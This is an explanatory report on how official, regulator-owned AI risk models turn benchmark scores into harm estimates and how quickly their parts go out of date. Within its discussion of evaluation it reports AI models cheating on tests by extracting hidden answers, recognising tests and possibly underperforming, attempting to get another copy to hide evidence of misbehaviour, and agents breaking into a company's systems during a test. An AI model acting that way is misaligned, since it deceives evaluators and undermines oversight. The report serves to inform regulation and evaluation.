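# How fast regulators must revise official AI risk models as capabilities change

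## What is a regulator-owned AI risk model, and which of its parts go out of date?

An official AI risk model is a calculation, owned by a public authority, that turns an AI system's test results into an estimate of catastrophic risk, such as the money or lives a society could expect to lose in a year through the system's misuse. The authority, not the company that built the system, decides which chains of events the calculation covers and which numbers go into it. Here, "AI model" means the trained system, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and "risk model" means the calculation of harm.

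Other industries have used such arithmetic for decades. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace its large-scale use in nuclear power to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which combined diagrams of possible accidents with estimates of how often each would happen. A reactor's physics stays roughly the same throughout its working life, but AI developers release stronger AI models every few months, and attackers, defenders and testing methods change too. A calculation that was sound when its makers set the numbers can therefore become misleading soon afterwards. Some parts of the calculation go wrong sooner than others, and an authority can lawfully correct some parts faster than others.

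### From a test score to a risk

An evaluation gives an AI model a set of tasks, and the score is usually the share it completes. Cybench consists of 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, covering cryptography, web security, forensics and the exploitation of software flaws. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compiles results showing that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. A score depends on the test protocol as well as the AI model. The protocol includes the tasks, the tools available, the number of attempts, the computation spent on each answer, the scoring rules, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the AI model tools and memory and lets it try repeatedly. A different scaffold can change the score even when the AI model is the same.

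Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, because a score of 55% does not measure how many criminals would use the AI model, which victims they would pick or what defences they would meet. The risk model's output has to be in units of harm and likelihood, because decision-makers weigh those. Looking at each score in isolation can also hide the danger of combined abilities, since two abilities that each look harmless may become dangerous once one attacker has both.

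The same gap separates two kinds of limit that a regulator might set. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a capability threshold as a level of ability at which an AI model needs extra safety measures. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, it might require that an AI model not raise, by more than a stated number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage. Koessler et al. consider risk thresholds more principled, because an ability matters only through the harm it leads to, but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release an AI model.

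A risk model links risk thresholds to capability thresholds. An authority could use it to estimate the risk from each new AI model and compare that estimate with a risk threshold. Or it could start with the level of harm it is prepared to tolerate, calculate the capability score at which the estimate would reach that level, and publish that score as a capability threshold. The second method is simpler to administer, but the published score goes out of date if the risk model behind it does.

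### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method for building such a calculation in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps, and a companion study applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The team first chose which scenarios to model. For cyberattacks, they combined types of attacker, from hobbyists to the best-equipped states, with types of target and methods of attack, which gave 560 possible combinations. They kept nine that history or expert opinion made plausible and in which they expected AI to matter, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small firms, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. They acknowledge that this selection favours attacks that have already happened, but argue that this is acceptable because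 the estimates look only 12 months ahead.

Decomposition comes second. Each scenario becomes a product of four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The chance of success is usually the most complicated, so the team splits it into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as gaining entry, moving through a network and extracting data. If every stage is necessary, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances of the stages, each conditional on the attacker having got through the one before:

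P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage n | stage n−1)

Dividing a risk model more finely makes each number easier to estimate and shows where an attack is most likely to fail. It also takes more work and can leave out routes that an expert would have considered without being asked to name them.

Third, the team estimates each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This baseline comes from crime statistics, company reports and past cases, and a specialist reviews every scenario. To test this review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario before sending it to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but it covers only one reviewer in one field.

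The fourth step is to choose the measurable indicators on which the estimates will depend. These could include experiments that compare people working with and without AI, or reports of real incidents. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and apply to any AI model. They looked for benchmarks that no AI model had mastered, that researchers trusted, and whose tasks resembled the attack in question. Of about two dozen cyber benchmarks, they used two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, so the team had to extrapolate even the phishing estimates from technical tasks.

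The fifth step, mapping, links those indicators to the factors. The team picked five tasks of rising difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked security experts what value a given factor would have if that task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve and attackers had full access to the model. Experts answered alone, discussed their reasons, and then revised their answers. Each answer consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The difference between an answer and the baseline is the uplift, the increase in danger due to AI assistance. Interpolating between the five points gives a curve with a value for any score.

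This step takes the most work. One scenario with ten factors needs 50 such answers from every expert, and Murray and colleagues report that it can take up to a month of part-time work. Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part, and they covered a single scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts, a language model prompted to answer as various specialists would.

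Aggregation comes last and uses Monte Carlo simulation, which carries uncertainty through a calculation by repeated random sampling. The program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, multiplies the values and stores the result. After many repetitions, the stored results form a distribution of expected annual harm, whose width reflects how unsure the experts are and how much they disagree. The distribution does not show how much worse an exceptionally bad year could be than an average one, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

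In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculation showed more risk with the AI models of October 2025 than without AI. But the method is still a prototype, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They note that the experts were simulated, and that the calculation leaves out defenders' reactions, assumes attackers get past all of an AI model's safeguards, and gives no total across scenarios.

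A commenter under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to dividing up the problem at all, arguing that experts would give better estimates if someone simply showed them what an AI model can do and asked for the annual risk. The commenter adds that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are not very informative about its potential impact. This is one reader's guess, but it has some support in the methodology itself, which acknowledges that a detailed breakdown can lose knowledge that experts draw on when asked about a broad outcome. However, a single overall judgement has no parts to update, so a regulator would need a new panel for every new AI model. With a decomposed calculation, the regulator can replace one outdated number and keep the rest, and a company that disputes the result can say which number it disputes.

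### An invented example

A small calculation makes the parts easier to see. All of its numbers are invented and describe no real threat. Suppose that an authority models one kind of attack and, on the calibration date, the day on which it fits the numbers to the evidence, finds the following:

- 50 attackers, each making 4 attempts a year;
- three independent steps, all of them necessary, each with a success chance of 0.119 when attackers use the best AI model then available;
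- 10 million dollars of harm for each successful attack.

An attempt succeeds with probability 0.119 × 0.119 × 0.119, or about 0.0017. The 200 attempts in a year therefore produce about 0.34 successes on average, roughly one every three years, and the expected harm is

50 × 4 × 0.119³ × $10 million ≈ $3.4 million a year.

Most years would pass without any loss, and a year with one success would cost 10 million dollars. A full version would replace each number with a range and use the mapping to derive the 0.119 from an AI model's benchmark score. The age of these numbers matters so much because three uncertain probabilities are multiplied together, so an error they all share compounds in the result.

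### Who owns the calculation

The SaferAI papers do not propose that a regulator should own all of this. Touzet and colleagues leave the design of institutions and the level of acceptable risk to policymakers, and they list the questions policymakers would have to settle, including who builds the risk model, who audits it and whether the results become public. They illustrate one option, in which regulators require developers to model the risks of their own AI models, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the resulting estimates with tolerance thresholds they set beforehand.

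*A call for better risk modelling*, another LessWrong post, suggests an intermediate arrangement in which the European Union's AI Office could make companies apply whichever risk models the scientific community agrees are the best available. Companies would still run the calculations but would no longer choose the models. With a regulator-owned model, the authority fixes the scenarios, the numbers and the mapping as well as the limit, and the developer supplies test results that it or an outside evaluator has obtained under the official test protocol.

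As of October 2026, no public authority appears to run a complete model of this kind for AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers who sign it, rather than regulators, to model systemic risks. Evidence about what a regulator-owned model would involve therefore has to come from prototypes such as SaferAI's, AI laws whose thresholds officials can update, and regulators in other fields that maintain their own risk models.

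The main argument for having the authority own the risk model is about incentives. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. A developer that builds its own risk model can lower the estimate through dozens of defensible choices, such as assuming slightly fewer attackers or a slightly lower chance at one step. An official risk model removes those choices, so two companies with the same test results get the same estimate. Developers still have some influence over the test results, for instance through how hard their testers try to bring out dangerous abilities.

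However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classifies some of the field's unresolved questions as lacking scientific or technical consensus, and a regulator that writes one calculation into law has to take a position on them. A regulator's model can also be slower to correct. A company can change a number in its own risk model the same afternoon it learns the number is wrong. If the number has legal force, a regulator may first have to consult the public, give reasons and wait for the change to take effect, and companies remain bound by the old number until then.

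### Five parts that age at different speeds

An official risk model has five parts that can go out of date separately: its indicators and their test protocol, the mapping, the parameters, the structure, and the tolerance threshold. The ranking of how quickly they go out of date is inferred from how each part works. SaferAI's cyber study cannot show drift over time because it was calibrated at only one date, October 2025.

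Indicators probably age fastest, because AI developers work directly on improving them. Once the best AI models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, the score no longer separates a dangerous AI model from a more dangerous one, so SaferAI looked for benchmarks on which AI models could still improve. The test protocol can fail even while the tasks remain hard. If testers use a weak scaffold or too few attempts, or if the AI model deliberately underperforms, the score comes out too low, and so does every number that depends on it. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model explicitly included the probability of such a failure, it would outweigh every other parameter.

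The mapping is designed to go out of date more slowly. The experts attached values to tasks that no AI model could yet solve, so a stronger AI model needs only a new score, and in the invented example 0.119 would rise without anyone amending the calculation. This works as long as a given score still reflects the abilities the experts assumed it did. They had to infer an AI model's wider abilities from the hardest task it could solve, and their experience was of the AI models of 2025. A later AI model could solve nothing harder and still be much better at planning a long operation, and the mapping would then understate the danger. Murray and colleagues note that AI models do not all master the tasks in the same order. An old mapping can also overstate the danger if defenders adopt AI faster than the experts expected.

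Parameters are the numbers inside the structure. Some of them, like the 0.119, change with the indicator through the mapping. Others depend mostly on the world outside AI and go out of date as fast as that world changes. The cyber study reports that ransom payments can fluctuate wildly from year to year and that data more than a year old may no longer describe the current situation, although the team often had to use such data because data was scarce. In the example, the 10 million dollars of harm would need updating from time to time even if AI progress stopped. This is the most routine kind of revision, since it replaces a statistic with a newer one and doesn't change the reasoning.

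The structure consists of the scenarios, the steps and the causal links between them. It may stay adequate for years and then fail abruptly. One case from the cyber study is the Cl0p ransomware group, which was once well known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. A risk model that still treats encryption as a necessary step includes an extra probability in its multiplication and so underestimates the attack's chance of success. AI could cause larger breaks of this kind. If AI agents began to launch attacks with no criminal group behind them, an estimate of "50 attackers" would no longer be meaningful, and changing the number would not fix the calculation. Murray and colleagues expect cyber risk models to be "constantly adapted and updated, retired and replaced by new models", which would include changes to their structure.

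The tolerance threshold is the amount of estimated risk that the authority will accept, which is what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. To set it, the authority must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Better measurement can inform these choices but not settle them, which is part of why Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Such limits can last a long time. In its 1988 guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration set the acceptable probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing at one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues still cited that figure in 2024, after more than three decades of change in aircraft.

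The limit on tolerable harm remains valid even if a stronger AI model pushes the estimated harm above it. A government may still decide to move the limit, perhaps because the benefits of AI have grown or because the public has become less willing to bear the risk, but that is a political decision with its own timetable. A capability threshold can go out of date because it expresses the tolerable risk as a test score. When the mapping between scores and risk becomes outdated, the same score allows more or less risk than the authority agreed to.

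## Why can the same evaluation score mean a different risk a year later?

A published mapping from evaluation scores to risk can stay the same for a year while AI models, testing conditions, and the positions of attackers and defenders all change. Most of these changes make the official risk estimate too low, but leaked test answers and better defences can make it too high.

### Scores at the ceiling

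When Murray and colleagues calibrated SaferAI's cyber risk model in October 2025, the best Cybench score was 55%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 100% in its system card (a developer's report on a new AI model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges ten times each, and the AI model solved them every time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, also scored 100% in that comparison, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%. One of the risk model's two indicators had therefore reached its ceiling about four months after calibration and two months after the study appeared. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer "sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

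It is less clear whether BountyBench, the other indicator, is still usable. The best score on it in SaferAI's study was 12.5%, which left far more room for improvement. Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview cover Cybench, a larger benchmark called CyberGym and a set of attacks on the Firefox browser, but not BountyBench.

The mapping fails once a benchmark is saturated, because it has no values beyond its highest point. In SaferAI's risk model, the factors that depend on Cybench, mostly those involving cryptography or creative use of tools, then stay at their top value. In the invented example from the previous section, suppose that the top value for each of the three steps is 0.2. The expected harm is then 50 × 4 × 0.2³ × $10 million, or $16 million a year, for the first AI model to reach the ceiling and for every later one. If a later AI model raises each chance to 0.3, the true figure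 is $54 million a year, but the official estimate is still $16 million.

The experts were also least sure of their answers at the top of the curve, so an authority that keeps using a saturated indicator is relying on the weakest part of its evidence. Murray and colleagues found that human experts' estimates of total risk spread further towards extreme values as the assumed capability rose. For some factors, the simulated experts predicted less uplift from a harder task than from an easier one, so a stronger AI model could be rated as safer.

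Benchmarks near their ceiling can also hide real differences between AI models. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI examined why people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was much better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were near their ceiling, so they barely showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. Some evaluators had also tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, while Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version in April. A regulator that recorded scores only by product name could have attached the weaker version's score to the stronger one.

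Anthropic's tests for the automation of AI research also became saturated. It had used a suite of programming tasks as rule-out tests, in which a low score is evidence that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had passed the thresholds on most of these tasks, and it discontinued the suite because the results could no longer rule anything out. Its other evidence included a survey of 16 technical staff. Eleven thought Opus 4.6 probably could not replace a junior researcher, even with three months of work on its scaffolds, while five thought it probably could with such work or already did. When Anthropic followed up with those five, it found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection. This may be a sensible way for a company to reach a judgement, but an official calculation needs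 an input that another assessor could reproduce.

Replacing the benchmark helps only until models reach the maximum score on the new one. In September 2026, Anthropic cited ExploitBench and ExploitGym among its main cyber evaluations for Claude Mythos 5.1. The same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to OpenAI figures listed by the software blogger Simon Willison, the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, and ExploitGym scores rose from 30.3% for Sol to 42.4% for Astra. An authority that had replaced Cybench with ExploitBench would already need another indicator, while ExploitGym could still measure some further improvement.

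### More computation for each answer

An AI model can improve its results without further training by computing for longer before each answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) shows how large the improvement can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. It doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, published results for six levels of reasoning effort on each of two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The reported costs are for the whole run.

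| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, though it scored higher with no reasoning than at low effort. The run at maximum effort cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning. A test protocol that caps spending may therefore give a different score from one that fixes reasoning effort, even though both appear to hold computation constant.

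Cyber tests provide similar evidence. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview several simulated computer networks to attack. It completed an attack on a simulated company that would take an expert over ten hours, which no other frontier AI model had managed. It failed on a network that simulated industrial equipment, but the testers had limited the number of tokens (the fragments of text used to measure computation) it could use. Anthropic reports that the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit, and so treats the results as a lower bound. A model may fail such a test only because the token limit was too low.

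Repeated attempts are another way to spend computation. For its cyber challenges, Anthropic counted Opus 4.6 as successful if any of 30 attempts worked, a measure known as pass@30, whereas its Cybench result for Mythos Preview was pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

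An AI model that solves a task 5% of the time will solve it at least once in 30 attempts about 79% of the time. SaferAI's mapping defines its indicator by what an AI model can do in a single attempt (pass@1). An attacker who can see whether an exploit has worked, and whose failures go unnoticed, can keep trying, so their chance of success is closer to 79%. As computation gets cheaper, more attackers can afford 30 attempts, and the same pass@1 score implies more risk. The test protocol becomes outdated first, because it no longer resembles what attackers would do, and the parameters that the mapping derives from the score are then too low.

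### New scaffolds

The two columns of ARC-AGI-3 results differ because of the scaffold. On the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI had built for the purpose. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize published both figures together. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

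ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare AI models from different developers under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what an AI model can do with its own developer's tools. For an official risk model, the Provider Adapter score may be the better guide to misuse, since paying customers may have those tools too, but only the Standard score allows a fair comparison between developers or between years. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the same harness was about 55.

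A better scaffold can move the same AI model above a regulatory threshold. One of Anthropic's discontinued tests asked AI models to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6's best result was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. A rule set at 8 hours of human work would have placed the model just below the limit with the standard scaffold and far above it with the experimental one. These are the best results from several attempts, so they overstate typical performance, but an attacker can also try several times and use the best result.

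Scaffolds can also raise the risk from AI models that are already in use. In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to write a scaffold to help a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 3, with a text-based task. Its best score was 0.975, above the threshold of 0.9. This is a single task, but it suggests that an authority may have to retest old models when new ones become good at writing scaffolds for them.

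### Faulty and leaked test items

Errors in the test also change what a score means. While preparing the Mythos Preview results, Anthropic found that its Cybench grading had marked some correct solutions as wrong, and warned that its new figures might not match earlier ones. Murray and colleagues took their 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from an Anthropic system card. If the same error affected that result, they placed the AI models of October 2025 too low on the curve, and part of the later rise to 100% came from corrected grading rather than more capable models.

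Leaked answers inflate scores. Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after an improved check flagged 11 cases in which the AI model had reached an answer by an unintended route. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Leaks could matter much more in a mapping like SaferAI's, which represents an AI model's ability by the hardest task it can solve, because a single leaked answer to a hard task could raise every parameter that depends on the benchmark.

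A test can also contain less evidence than its size suggests. Anthropic's Firefox evaluation gave each AI model 250 attempts to turn a crash in an old version of the browser into a working exploit, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. Almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs, whichever group it started from. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier AI models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on its previous score. Anthropic's explanation, based on a few transcripts, is that Sonnet had been spending its effort on the two bugs because they looked promising, but could not exploit them. A mapping that treated the original score as a general measure of exploit skill would have underrated Sonnet 4.6.

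A regulator can correct grading errors and leaks by rescoring, as long as it has kept the full transcripts. But if the test items measure something narrower than the experts assumed, rescoring doesn't help, and the regulator needs different items and new expert estimates.

### Cheating and awareness of being tested

Sometimes testers have complete records and still cannot agree on a score. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the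 expected answer.

The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Several of the longest and most informative tasks then have no data at all.
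- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though they come from the same AI model and the same recorded attempts. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Even an honest AI model would have been hard to measure at this level, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol's software and research skills were not far beyond those of the best existing AI models. That judgement is reasonable, but a regulator that owns its risk model in order to depend less on developers could not be comfortable relying on scores that a developer supplied.

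Whether to count cheating as failure depends on which parameter the score will be used to estimate. If the parameter is the chance of completing ordinary programming work, counting cheating as failure makes sense. If it is the chance of breaking into a computer, an AI model that gains access to hidden source code has shown some of that skill, and recording a failure leaves that evidence out of the score. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often an AI model cheats, so a small change to the prompt could shift the score with no change in ability.

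Awareness of being tested is harder to correct for, because it may leave no trace in the transcript. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use, even when it doesn't mention this. This awareness makes a capability score too low only if the AI model also deliberately underperforms, and thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the effect on results has been small so far. He expects later versions to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

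The problem is worse for indicators of behaviour, such as how often an AI model deceives its users. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents, including attempts by the AI model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected these, but says it could become more worried if future AI models misbehave much less in tests, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of misbehaviour could come from a safe AI model or from one that hides its misbehaviour well, and a mapping that treats low rates as safe would badly underestimate the risk from the second. METR thinks that telling the two apart takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

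### Price, access and defences

The risk behind a score can change even if the AI model and the test stay the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version of their risk model could also multiply its risk estimate by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left this factor out because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of the best AI models.

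Anthropic gave unusually narrow access to Mythos Preview, restricting it to vetted partners who were to use it to secure their own systems. If only one attacker in ten could get access to an AI model, and the other nine could do no harm without it, the $3.4 million of annual harm in the invented example would fall to $340,000. If another developer later released a model with the same 100% score on Cybench for anyone to download, the estimate would return to $3.4 million solely because every attacker could use it.

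Price affects risk by changing the number of attackers and how many attempts each one makes. If the cost of running an AI model halves and each attacker makes eight attempts a year instead of four, the expected harm doubles. Benchmark scores don't measure this, so the authority has to collect data on prices and criminal activity separately.

Better defences can reduce the risk. Mozilla fixed the bugs from Anthropic's evaluation in Firefox 148. An AI model that exploits them perfectly in Firefox 147 will always score high on that test, but the exploits won't work against anyone who has updated. The networks that Mythos Preview fully defeated had weak security and no active defenders, so the danger implied by that result depends on how many real networks are like them. If better security cut the attacker's chance of success at each of the three steps in the invented example by a fifth, the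 expected harm would fall by almost half, to about $1.7 million.

Murray and colleagues leave defenders' response out of their estimate because, they argue, attackers probably adopt AI faster. That argument gets weaker the longer a regulator uses the estimate. A regulator that revises its numbers only when AI models improve will sometimes overstate the risk, and developers would have good reason to complain.

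### When a new number is not enough

Changes in price, access and ordinary defences are usually the easiest to account for. The calculation already includes the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success at each step, so the authority can update those values. If the calculation has no factor for access, the authority has to add one, but the rest stays the same.

When a benchmark is saturated, the authority has to replace it with harder tasks and ask experts what each one implies. Raising the top value of the mapping wouldn't help, because all the AI models at the ceiling would still get the same estimate. Using several benchmarks at once would make the risk model less dependent on any one of them, but Murray and colleagues point out that this multiplies the number of questions. With five levels on each of two benchmarks, each factor has 25 combinations, so a scenario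 with ten factors would need 250 estimates from every expert instead of 50.

A change in computing budget, scaffold or scoring rule calls for a new test protocol. Regulators can't simply apply the old mapping from scores to risk to the new scores, because the experts assumed the old test conditions. If a regulator moved from something like ARC Prize's Standard harness to something like its Provider Adapter, an AI model's score could rise by 37 points at once. The official risk estimate would rise with it, even though attackers might have had the better tools for months. The regulator would need to run some of the same AI models under both protocols to see how much of the change came from the test.

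The hardest repairs involve the structure. SaferAI's calculation starts from human attackers who use AI and make a certain number of separate attempts. Many AI agents working together would not fit this picture. Suppose that ten agents attack one target in the invented example, and that each has a chance of 0.119 at each of the three steps. If they work separately, the chance that at least one gets through all three steps is

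1 − (1 − 0.119³)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

Now suppose that they share their progress. When one agent completes a step, all ten can start on the next. The chance that at least one of them completes a given step is 1 − (1 − 0.119)¹⁰, or about 72%, and the chance that the group completes all three is

0.72³ ≈ 37%.

This assumes that the agents' chances are independent and that the defenders don't react to the failures, so the result is an upper estimate, not a forecast. But the group is about 22 times as likely to succeed as the same ten agents working apart, even though no individual agent is more capable. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time would give the same score in both cases. The authority could imitate the effect by replacing 0.119 with 0.72, but the new number would no longer represent what the experts estimated, and it would be wrong for a group of any other size. The structure needs new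 parts for the number of agents and for how they share what they find.

Entirely new kinds of attack cause a related problem. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so the authority has to estimate from scratch how many people would try. For attacks that nobody has thought of yet, there isn't even a scenario to make an estimate for, and Murray and colleagues accept that their method can't model them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, an attack with no human attacker to count.

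## How old can a parameter get before the model misleads?

An official risk model's numbers describe the AI models that existed when the authority took its measurements, so the risk model goes out of date even if the benchmark can still measure improvement, the test protocol matches what attackers do, and the risk model's structure still fits. A short formula gives the maximum age those measurements can reach before the risk model misleads. To use it, an authority has to know how fast AI capabilities grow and how much harm each increase adds, and the second is harder to find out.

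### The age limit

Let T be the revision interval, the time between one revision taking effect and the next. Let L be the processing lag, the time from taking a measurement to the legal effect of the revision that uses it. On the day a revision takes effect, its data are already L old. The revision then stays in force for T, so just before the next one replaces it, the data are T + L old. If the relevant capability doubles every D months, the official risk model has by then missed

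(T + L) / D

doublings. An authority that is willing to miss at most k doublings therefore needs

T + L ≤ kD.

If regulators revise a model yearly, using data that are already six months old, the data will be 18 months old by the next revision. If capability doubles every four months, it will double four and a half times in those 18 months, growing about 23-fold.

The best-known measurements of D use the time horizon at a success rate of either 50% or 80%. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the 50% horizons of 14 AI models on a larger set of tasks. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days (which METR rounds to seven months) since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, fitted its own curve to METR's 80% horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.2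 months since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

| Doubling time | Source | Oldest data, k = ½ | Oldest data, k = 1 | Oldest data, k = 2 | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 1.5 months | 2.9 months | 5.9 months | 17-fold |
| about 4 months | AISI, from METR's data since late 2024 | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months | 8-fold |
| about 7 months | METR, since 2019 | 3.5 months | 7 months | 14 months | 3.3-fold |

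These ages include the lag. If the authority needs three months to process a measurement and capability doubles every 89 days, capability will have doubled before the revision takes effect, so no revision interval is short enough for k = 1. Shortening either the lag or the interval by a month lowers the maximum age by a month, but shortening the lag reduces the average age more. The average over a cycle is L + T/2, so it falls by a full month if the lag is a month shorter and by half a month if the interval is.

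Some of the lag is technical. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation process that typically takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators set up access, choose a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, launch about 1,000 runs, restart those that break, and have several people check suspicious results for cheating. If the authority then asks experts what the result implies, that could take up to another month of part-time work, based on SaferAI's experience. Together, these steps take about six weeks, or half of the 89-day doubling time, before anyone drafts a legal text. METR also has limited capacity, and it has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent AI models without a published horizon, so an authority that relied on outside measurements would sometimes have had none.

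The formula applies to numbers that stay fixed between revisions. Parameters that SaferAI's mapping derives from a benchmark score can track capabilities without a revision until the benchmark reaches its ceiling, as Cybench soon did. After that, the formula applies to them too.

### Twelve months without a revision

How many missed doublings an authority can accept depends on how much harm each one adds. In the invented example, three steps each had a success chance of 0.119, and the expected harm was $3.4 million a year. Suppose that each step would take a skilled human 16 hours and that the best AI model's time horizon on the calibration date is 4 hours. Suppose also that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1:

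p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t))),

where h is the time horizon, t is the length of the step and s is the slope, which sets how much each doubling of the horizon helps. With s = 1, a 4-hour horizon and a 16-hour step, p is 0.119. If the horizon then doubles every four months, the true figures change as follows.

| Months since calibration | Time horizon | Success chance per step | Expected annual harm |
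|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 0.119 | $3.4 million |
| 4 | 8 hours | 0.269 | $39 million |
| 8 | 16 hours | 0.500 | $250 million |
| 12 | 32 hours | 0.731 | $781 million |

An authority that did not revise its estimate in that year would still be publishing $3.4 million, which is about 230 times too low. The first doubling raises the harm more than elevenfold, but the third raises it only about threefold, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the total cannot exceed $2 billion. The proportional error therefore grows fastest while the success chances are low and the official figure looks reassuring. With a seven-month doubling time, the success chance after a year is 0.429 and the harm is about $158 million, or 47 times the starting figure.

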